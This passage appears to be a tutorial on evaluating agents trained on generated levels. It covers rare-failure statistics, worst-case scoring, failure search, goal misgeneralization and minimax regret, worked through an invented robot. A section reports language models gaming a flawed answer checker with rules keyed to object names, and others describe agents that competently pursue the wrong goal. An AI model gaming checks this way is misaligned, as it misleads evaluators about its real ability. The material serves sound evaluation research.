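If the robot crosses all 1,000 grids at setting 0, its failure rate on such grids could still be about 0.3%. The standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, so it doesn't reflect this uncertainty. A robot that fails on a share p of all such grids has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of crossing all 1,000, which is about 5% for p = 0.3%. In general, n levels without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

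If a robot fails on one grid in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 grids to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. To measure that rate to within about 20%, they need around 100 failures, which takes about a million grids. An average score is little help here. A robot with a 99.9% success rate fails ten times as often as one with a 99.99% rate, but both scores look almost perfect.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found failures this rare in agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent of the five fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

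### Scoring the worst share of levels

If failures are more common but concentrated on certain levels, testers can score the agent on its worst levels alone. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, do this as follows:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels that can be solved.
2. Run the agent ten times on each.
3. Select the levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%.
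4. Run the agent again on those levels, and average only the new results.

The result estimates the agent's average success on the part of the level distribution it handles worst. Statisticians call this kind of measure conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The fourth step is necessary because some levels look hard only through bad luck. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each of 2,000 levels. With four attempts at each, about a sixteenth of the levels will show no successes and a quarter will show one. The worst quarter would appear to have a success rate of 19%, although the true rate is 50%. They therefore run every level in two separate rounds, pick the worst levels using the results of one round, score those levels using the results of the other, then swap the rounds.

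New runs remove this downward bias, but the selection can still include some levels where the agent was just unlucky and miss some where it truly performs badly. The score will then tend to be higher than the agent's true average on its worst levels. More attempts per level in the second step reduce this problem.

In Rutherford and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot steered around obstacles using laser distance readings. All the training methods did about equally well over the full set of levels, but on the worst levels, the researchers' own method, which trains on levels that the agent solves only some of the time, did clearly better. It also did best on the worst mazes in Minigrid, but when the researchers halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed very similarly. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) later used the same test to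 compare methods on Minigrid.

Scoring methods on only the hardest levels does not always change their ranking. For four of the five robots in Gilewicz and colleagues' study, the leading methods on the hardest quarter of the easier random levels were also among the leaders on average. Both scores are still worth calculating because nobody can know beforehand whether they will give the same ranking.

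For the invented robot, though, a worst-share score may add nothing to the overall success rate. If every attempt at a given grid has the same result and the robot crosses 90% of grids, its worst 10% are the ones it fails. It scores 0% on those and 60% on the worst quarter, whatever the failures have in common. The designers would learn more by scoring particular kinds of grid separately, such as those where the shortest route doubles back.

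### Searching for failures

Testers who only want to see how an agent fails do not need to choose levels at random. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They then generated many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

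They tested the search on the humanoid and on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall on a generated track. The table gives the median and range, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes to the first failure.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, retrying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, needed a median of about 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, probably because that agent had learned to handle those conditions.

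The search found a fall within about 33 episodes, but a failure rate of one in 33 would overstate the humanoid's risk of falling by a factor of more than 3,000. The number of failures found depends on how well the search works and how long it runs. If the search finds none, there may still be failures in places it didn't cover.

Testers can still estimate the failure rate from such a test if they know how much more or less often they chose each kind of level than the generator would have. They use importance sampling, which weights each result by the level's probability under the generator divided by its probability in the test.

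Suppose 1% of the robot's grids have the charger at the end of a long corridor, and the testers make these half of a 1,000-grid test. Each corridor grid gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary grid gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the robot fails only on 100 corridor grids, the raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. A single failure on an ordinary grid would nearly double that estimate. Even if the robot passes all 500 ordinary grids in the test, its true failure rate on ordinary grids could still be about 0.6%, so the true overall rate could be several times the estimate.

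Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. The estimate for the humanoid needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and the estimate for the car needed 750, compared with 11,000. They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After all the random tests, 36 had never fallen, so they couldn't use those results to choose among the 36. The agent they chose with importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

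The predictor works only if the finished agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. If the finished agent has a new weakness, the test may rarely include the levels that reveal it, and the estimate will often be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, warns that estimates can become unstable or collapse for this reason, even when the test produces many failures. Searches for individual failures usually find only some of the ways a system can fail, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

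A language model's failures can cluster heavily around particular details in a question. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems. They asked each model every question several times and counted a failure when the most common answer was wrong. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers used a program that starts with random questions, notes which names and numbers appear in the failures, and chooses them more often in the next round. The program needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing to reach the same precision.

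The saving was much smaller in other cases, and the researchers left out model-problem pairs with too few failures to measure. The method is therefore unproven for the rarest failures, but it distinguished models that an ordinary test would rank as equal. On one problem, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

### Unsolvable levels and time limits

Impossible levels lower every agent's score, as in *Jumper*, and can ruin a worst-share score. If 5% of levels are impossible, the score on the worst 5% reflects only the generator's faults. Testers should remove such levels before they run the agent. If they wait until they see the results, they may look for faults only in the levels the agent failed. When no solver exists, testers can report the best reference agent's score as a rough guide to what is achievable.

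A time limit can also make levels impossible. Gilewicz and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the robot walked a certain distance without falling. Spot, a robot that is slow for its size, would have failed about half its levels in their standard six-second episodes even if it had walked perfectly on flat ground, so they gave it 15.6 seconds. Because the commands also included turns, Spot would still have covered the required distance on only about 62% of its levels if it had followed them perfectly, against 95% for another robot. A raw score of 50% would therefore be much more impressive for Spot than for the other robot.

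Evaluators should count timeouts separately from other failures and should not judge speed from successful episodes alone. A robot that crosses only easy grids will have a short average route, because the average leaves out the longer routes in the grids it failed.

### Choosing the best of several runs

The Procgen competition counted each finalist's best of three runs, and some research papers have used similar rules. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, an Atari method, relied on a kind of maximum score. This made CURL seem better than a rival, DER, which was scored at the end of training. When the researchers scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

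Designers who want one good robot can reasonably train five and keep the best. If they choose it by its score on the development grids, its score on new grids is a fair estimate of that robot's performance. They need to report the scores of all five if they are making a claim about the training method.

### A sample report

The following report on the invented robot shows how these pieces fit together. All the numbers are invented.

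- Claim: a robot trained on settings 0 to 6 can cross grids with more walls than it met in training.
- Pass marks, fixed before training: 80% at setting 7, 70% at setting 8 and 60% at setting 9. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the mark.
- Test: generator version 1.0, with 1,000 new grids at each setting and one attempt at each grid. The testers drew the seeds after training ended. A solver confirmed that every grid has a route, and the limit was 100 moves.
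- Robots: five training runs with identical settings. The designers named run 1 as the main robot before the test. The reference robot trained on all ten settings.

| Setting | Used in training | Run 1, % crossed | Lowest and highest of five runs | Reference robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 100 (at least 99.7) | 100–100 | 100 |
| 1 | yes | 99 ± 0.6 | 98–99 | 99 |
| 2 | yes | 98 ± 0.9 | 97–99 | 98 |
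| 3 | yes | 97 ± 1.1 | 96–98 | 97 |
| 4 | yes | 95 ± 1.4 | 94–96 | 96 |
| 5 | yes | 93 ± 1.6 | 91–94 | 94 |
| 6 | yes | 90 ± 1.9 | 88–92 | 92 |
| 7 | no | 84 ± 2.3 | 58–86 | 87 |
| 8 | no | 76 ± 2.6 | 39–79 | 81 |
| 9 | no | 67 ± 2.9 | 22–70 | 75 |

- Main result: run 1 reached all three pass marks. It was 2 points behind the reference robot at setting 6 and 8 points behind at setting 9.
- Training method: four of the five runs passed. Run 4 crossed 89% of grids at setting 6 but only 58%, 39% and 22% at settings 7, 8 and 9. With five runs, the true share of runs that would pass could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.
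- Memorization: run 1 averaged 96.2% on recent training grids and 96.0% on new grids at settings 0 to 6, with equal weight for each setting.
- Type of failure: at setting 9, run 1 crossed 120 of the 300 grids whose shortest route doubles back, and 550 of the other 700.
- Time limit: with 1,000 moves instead of 100, run 1's score at setting 9 rose from 67% to 68%.
- Guided search: a separate search at setting 0 found three grids that run 1 could not cross. All three had walls on two sides of the charger. The table does not include them, and they do not give a failure rate.
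- Not tested: grids from any other generator.

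## Checking whether the agent has learned the generator

The robot in the sample report reached all its pass marks, but the charger was in the right-hand column of every training and test grid. Two policies could explain its scores. The robot may be charger-seeking, which means it finds the charger wherever it is and drives there, or column-seeking, which means it looks for its destination only in the right-hand column. Both policies produce the same moves on any grid that the generator can make.

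Testing on more seeds can't distinguish the two policies. If R(π₁, c) = R(π₂, c) for every context c that the generator can produce, they have the same average return over any set of those contexts, however large, secret or difficult. Both robots would get the same score on a million hidden grids at setting 9. The training reward can't distinguish them either, because both earn the same reward on every grid. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general problem in machine learning. When two functions do equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere, which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance.

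New seeds change the walls but leave the charger in the same column. A robot that succeeds only because it has learned that column has overfitted to the generator.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun levels follow a similar pattern, with the coin always at the right end. The agents that completed about 98% of new levels in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment could have learned either to collect coins or only to run to the end.

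Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these possibilities by moving the coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

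The researchers then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted how often each agent missed the coin and ran to the end. When 2% of the training levels had random coins, the agents did this far less often, and larger shares helped further. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000, so a few thousand levels with random coins reduced an error that training on the usual levels alone did not prevent.

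An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained only with coins at the end collected the coin more often than this estimate, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many. Their agents, too, typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their scores, so they probably collected most coins by accident. The two studies also differ in other ways, but training on so many levels clearly didn't prevent the failure. After a small change to the generator, which placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

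Other games may need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner. In the test, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner during training, the agents improved, but they still relied partly on location until the area was quite large.

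It was also unclear whether the CoinRun agents were moving right or heading for the wall behind the coin. The researchers replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached it in 114 episodes, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Yet its value function, which predicts future reward, was highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no clear difference. Someone who inspected only the value function would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

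### Correcting the goal after training

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to correct an agent's goal without giving it any reward in the new levels. Their method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, works as follows:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right end.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins and records the first 50 steps of each, without learning whether it earned a reward.
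3. The algorithm compares these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training, and proposes two possible reward functions. In the experiment, one rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each function and chooses between them.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

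A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximizes the average of the two functions. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels where the coins had been moved.

| Policy | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Crude policy that chooses at random among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 points better than a crude policy that never looks at the screen, and Armstrong and colleagues think this may be because the agent avoids monsters and pits. Without the crude policy for comparison, a reader might think that the agent had half learned to collect coins.

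With ACE, the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, although the paper presents the method as a solution. The comparison also lacks an agent trained with rewards for moved coins, so readers can't tell how many of those misses come from the wrong goal and how many from hard levels. ACE also needs recordings from levels where the coin has moved. Designers who can generate such levels and reward the agent in them could more simply include them in training. ACE would be more useful where an agent can observe new situations but nobody can score what it does there.

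### Minimax regret

Even if the generator sometimes moves the charger, the robot may learn little from those grids if they are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied this problem. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly on it and still do badly at the real task. Their training mixture is

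p_train = (1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_distinguishing,

where α is the share of distinguishing levels.

Suppose α is 1% for the invented robot. The column-seeking policy performs perfectly on 99% of the grids, so it loses at most 1 percentage point of average return. If training typically gets within 2 points of the best possible average, it may well stop at this policy.

To avoid this, the researchers train for low regret instead of high average return. Regret is the return that an agent could have earned on a level but didn't:

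Regret(π, c) = max R(π′, c) − R(π, c), where the maximum is over all policies π′.

On a grid with the charger in column 3, the best robot gets a return of 1. A column-seeking robot that misses the charger gets 0, so its regret is 1. On an impossible grid, every robot gets a return of 0 and has a regret of 0. A program that selects grids with high regret therefore won't waste practice on impossible ones, but a program that selects grids with low returns might.

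A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The column-seeking policy isn't minimax-regret, however rare the moved chargers are, because its regret is 1 on some grids where the charger has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also has an average return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels.

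Real training programs can only approximate this. The researchers compared three:

- Domain randomization samples levels from the fixed mixture.
- Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those.
- ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels and keeps the edited versions that have high regret.

Estimating regret on a level requires the best possible return. The practical version substitutes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. The researchers also tried an idealized version in which a solver calculates the true maximum.

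They tested the training methods in three grid games, with α, the share of distinguishing levels, between 0.001% and 10%. In *Cheese in the Corner*, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until α reached about 10%. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In *Cheese on a Dish*, where the agent has to learn to look for the cheese instead of the dish it usually lies on, domain randomization worked from about 1%. ACCEL with the solver did very well in all three games at every share above zero.

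The method failed in *Keys and Chests* when ACCEL had to use the practical estimate. Agents earn rewards for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most of the keys were useless. Agents rarely earned a high return on these levels by chance, so the program underestimated the achievable return. Its regret estimates were therefore low, and it neglected the levels that the agent most needed. The agents did worse than with domain randomization.

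If the generator never produces distinguishing levels, the regret-based programs cannot find any. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its edits can create such levels. For the robot, the editing program would have to be able to move the charger, which amounts to changing the generator. The method also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, which designers may have given little thought to.

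### Regularities in puzzles for language models

Generated puzzles for language models have similar regularities. An earlier generator for sliding-tile puzzles always put the blank tile in the bottom right corner. *MentisOculi* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, puts it anywhere because a fixed corner would "enable shortcut strategies". This is a weakness in the earlier generator, but not evidence that any model exploited it.

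*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that some models, including the GPT-5 family, exploited a flaw in the program that checked their answers. The models were asked to work out a general rule from examples, but some gave rules that depended on the names of particular objects, such as "train0". These rules passed the ordinary check and failed when the researchers renamed the objects and kept the logic the same. Such answers became more common as the puzzles got harder. When the researchers trained a model using the ordinary check as its reward, the gap between its scores on the two checks widened. Although the flaw was in the checking program rather than the puzzle generator, renaming would also expose a model that relied on names because of how the generator assigned them.

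A few trivial puzzles can also account for a model's entire score. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) tested two models on a generated puzzle called *Checkers Jumping*. The models got identical scores, and a program that never moved a piece would have matched them, because both models solved only the puzzles that were already in their goal position.

A model can learn an unintended rule even from the examples in its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables. The model was supposed to request any unknown values and then calculate the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?"

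Tests that only make the puzzles harder would miss many such habits. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model trained on logic puzzles about up to seven people with six characteristics each, such as their pets. The hardest test puzzles had one more characteristic but came from the same generator. This tests whether the model can solve larger puzzles, but it wouldn't detect a habit that works at all sizes. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test that differs more from the training tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on puzzles in its final stages, and it improved on difficult mathematics problems as well as on larger puzzles. Habits tied to the layout of the puzzles are unlikely to explain the improvement in mathematics.

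### Four checks, applied to the robot

Before training, the designers listed the features that never vary. The first check is to look for gaps in that list. Besides the charger's column, it should include the starting column, the number of chargers and the size of the grid. It should also include anything that follows from these choices, such as the charger always being seven columns from the start.

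Episode length belongs on the list too. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields for protection. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

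Filters that discard unsuitable levels can add regularities that are hard to see in the rest of the code. The *Minesweeper* generator in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) keeps only boards that a player can finish without guessing, so a model trained on them never has to decide when a guess is worthwhile. Designers should also look for features that rarely vary. *PuzzleClone* (2025) warns that its easy puzzles are overrepresented because random draws seldom produce a solvable hard puzzle.

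The next check is to change one item on the list and keep everything else the same. The designers can take 1,000 of the robot's test grids at setting 3, leave every wall in place, and move the charger to a random reachable square in columns 1 to 6. Most routes become shorter, so difficulty would be an unlikely cause of a large drop in the score. If the robot fails, the designers can make further changes to narrow down the cause. For example, they can put the start on the right and the charger on the left to see whether the robot heads for the right-hand column or for the side opposite its start.

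Another way to identify the cue an agent follows is to make two cues conflict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to look for the colour. The robot's designers could run the same test with the charger's colour and shape.

The third check is to score a crude policy that uses only the suspected cue. For the robot, this could be a short program that is given the positions of the walls but not the charger. It takes the shortest route to the right-hand column, then searches along it. The designers can also run the trained robot with the charger hidden from view, as Shah and colleagues did with the coin. A reference robot trained with chargers in every column shows what is achievable. The following results are invented.

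| Policy | Ordinary grids, % crossed | Charger moved, % crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 97 | 26 |
| Run 1, charger hidden | 71 | 25 |
| Crude policy | 99 | 24 |
| Reference robot, chargers in every column | 96 | 97 |

The crude policy scores 99% on the ordinary test, so a robot could pass that test without ever looking for the charger. On the changed grids, run 1 does hardly better than the crude policy, and hiding the charger makes almost no difference. The scores are above zero because any route to the right-hand column crosses at least six of the roughly 36 open squares in between, so the robot runs into the charger by accident in at least about a sixth of the grids.

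Some researchers run this kind of check before they publish a test. In *PetriBench*, Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026) generated questions about Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places according to fixed rules. They checked that simple statistics of a diagram did not reliably predict the answer, and they shuffled the labels to hide the order in which the program had built the diagram. The *Minesweeper* generator goes further and keeps a board only if a simple policy fails to solve it within the allowed number of turns and a better policy succeeds. This removes boards that are too easy, but it also leaves only boards on which the better policy works.

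The last check is to test the robot on levels from another source. The designers could ask a programmer who hasn't seen the existing code to write a new generator from a description of the task. It might produce mazes, or rooms joined by doors, with the charger in the middle. A few other people could draw 50 grids by hand. Testing on these levels can expose regularities that nobody put on the list, such as the starting position in one of Justesen's handmade *Frogs* levels. But many things change at once, so the results are harder to interpret. If the robot does badly and a reference robot trained on similar levels does well, the designers should go back to changing one feature at a time.

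### Lost ability or the wrong goal

A robot that crosses only 26% of the changed grids may have lost its ability to navigate, or it may be driving efficiently to the wrong place. The simplest way to find out is to record where it goes. If 700 of its 740 failures end in the right-hand column after a short, direct route, it can still navigate but is pursuing the wrong goal. If it mostly gets stuck in dead ends or goes back and forth, it has lost its ability to navigate.

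Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that an agent's behaviour is goal-directed. Their method compares how probable a recorded path would be for an agent heading towards some goal with how probable it would be for a "device", which responds in fixed ways to whatever is directly in front of it. On simulated paths in a 20×20 grid, the probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for paths that led directly to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to meet a memorized route. The method requires a list of possible goals and soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

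Shah and colleagues suggest another approach, which counts a model as capable of a task if it needs only a little extra training to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. The designers could train the robot from run 1 and an untrained robot on the same few hundred grids with moved chargers. If the robot from run 1 learns to reach the charger much sooner than the untrained one, it already had most of the necessary skills. Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional. They also use "goal" only to describe behaviour, so a robot can have the wrong goal in this sense without any internal representation of one.

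The distinction matters because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a helpless one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a guide. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it closely and lost points at every wrong sphere. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included the penalties.

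### Whether a second generator only moves the problem

A second generator has its own regularities, so a model that trains on both generators may simply learn both sets. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found evidence of this with BERT, an early language model. They gave it facts and rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asked whether a statement followed from them. They wrote two generators for these problems. The rules-first generator chooses facts and rules at random and then computes which statements follow. The answers-first generator chooses which statements are true and then creates rules that fit.

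The researchers also made a variant of the answers-first generator in which true statements tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of reasoning steps needed. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
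| Answers-first | Answers-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Variant | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Training on both generators gave excellent results on both, but accuracy on the variant's harder problems collapsed again. Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT could solve all these problems with the right weights, so the network was large enough for the task.

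Both generators can produce every problem of this type, so no feature is fixed, but some features predict the answer well enough to be useful. For example, adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Zhang and colleagues could largely remove this cue by balancing the problems, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all together is infeasible. Designers who look only for features that never vary would miss such cues.

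Later evidence is more encouraging. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes models that learned to decide whether a logical formula can be true. In one training set, formulas with opposite answers differed by a single token, so overall statistics such as length were little help in predicting the answer. The models, which also wrote out their reasoning, remained nearly perfect on formulas from other sources with the same number of variables. The matched formulas and the written reasoning may both have helped, but the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

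A second generator can reduce the problem, especially if it is used only for testing, but doesn't eliminate it. A robot that has never practised on the second generator can't have learned that generator's patterns, so any habit that helps it there must work on both generators. The two should differ in ways that matter for the robot's real job. If both always put the charger against an outer wall, a robot that searches only along the edges will pass both tests.

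The robot's designers can now repair their generator. Version 1.1 could put the charger on a random reachable square in half the training grids. Such grids need not be as rare as the random coins in CoinRun, because the program can make as many as the designers want. They then have to train new robots and repeat all the tests. Moved chargers will no longer test the robots on anything unfamiliar, so the designers should keep the second generator and the hand-drawn grids out of training.
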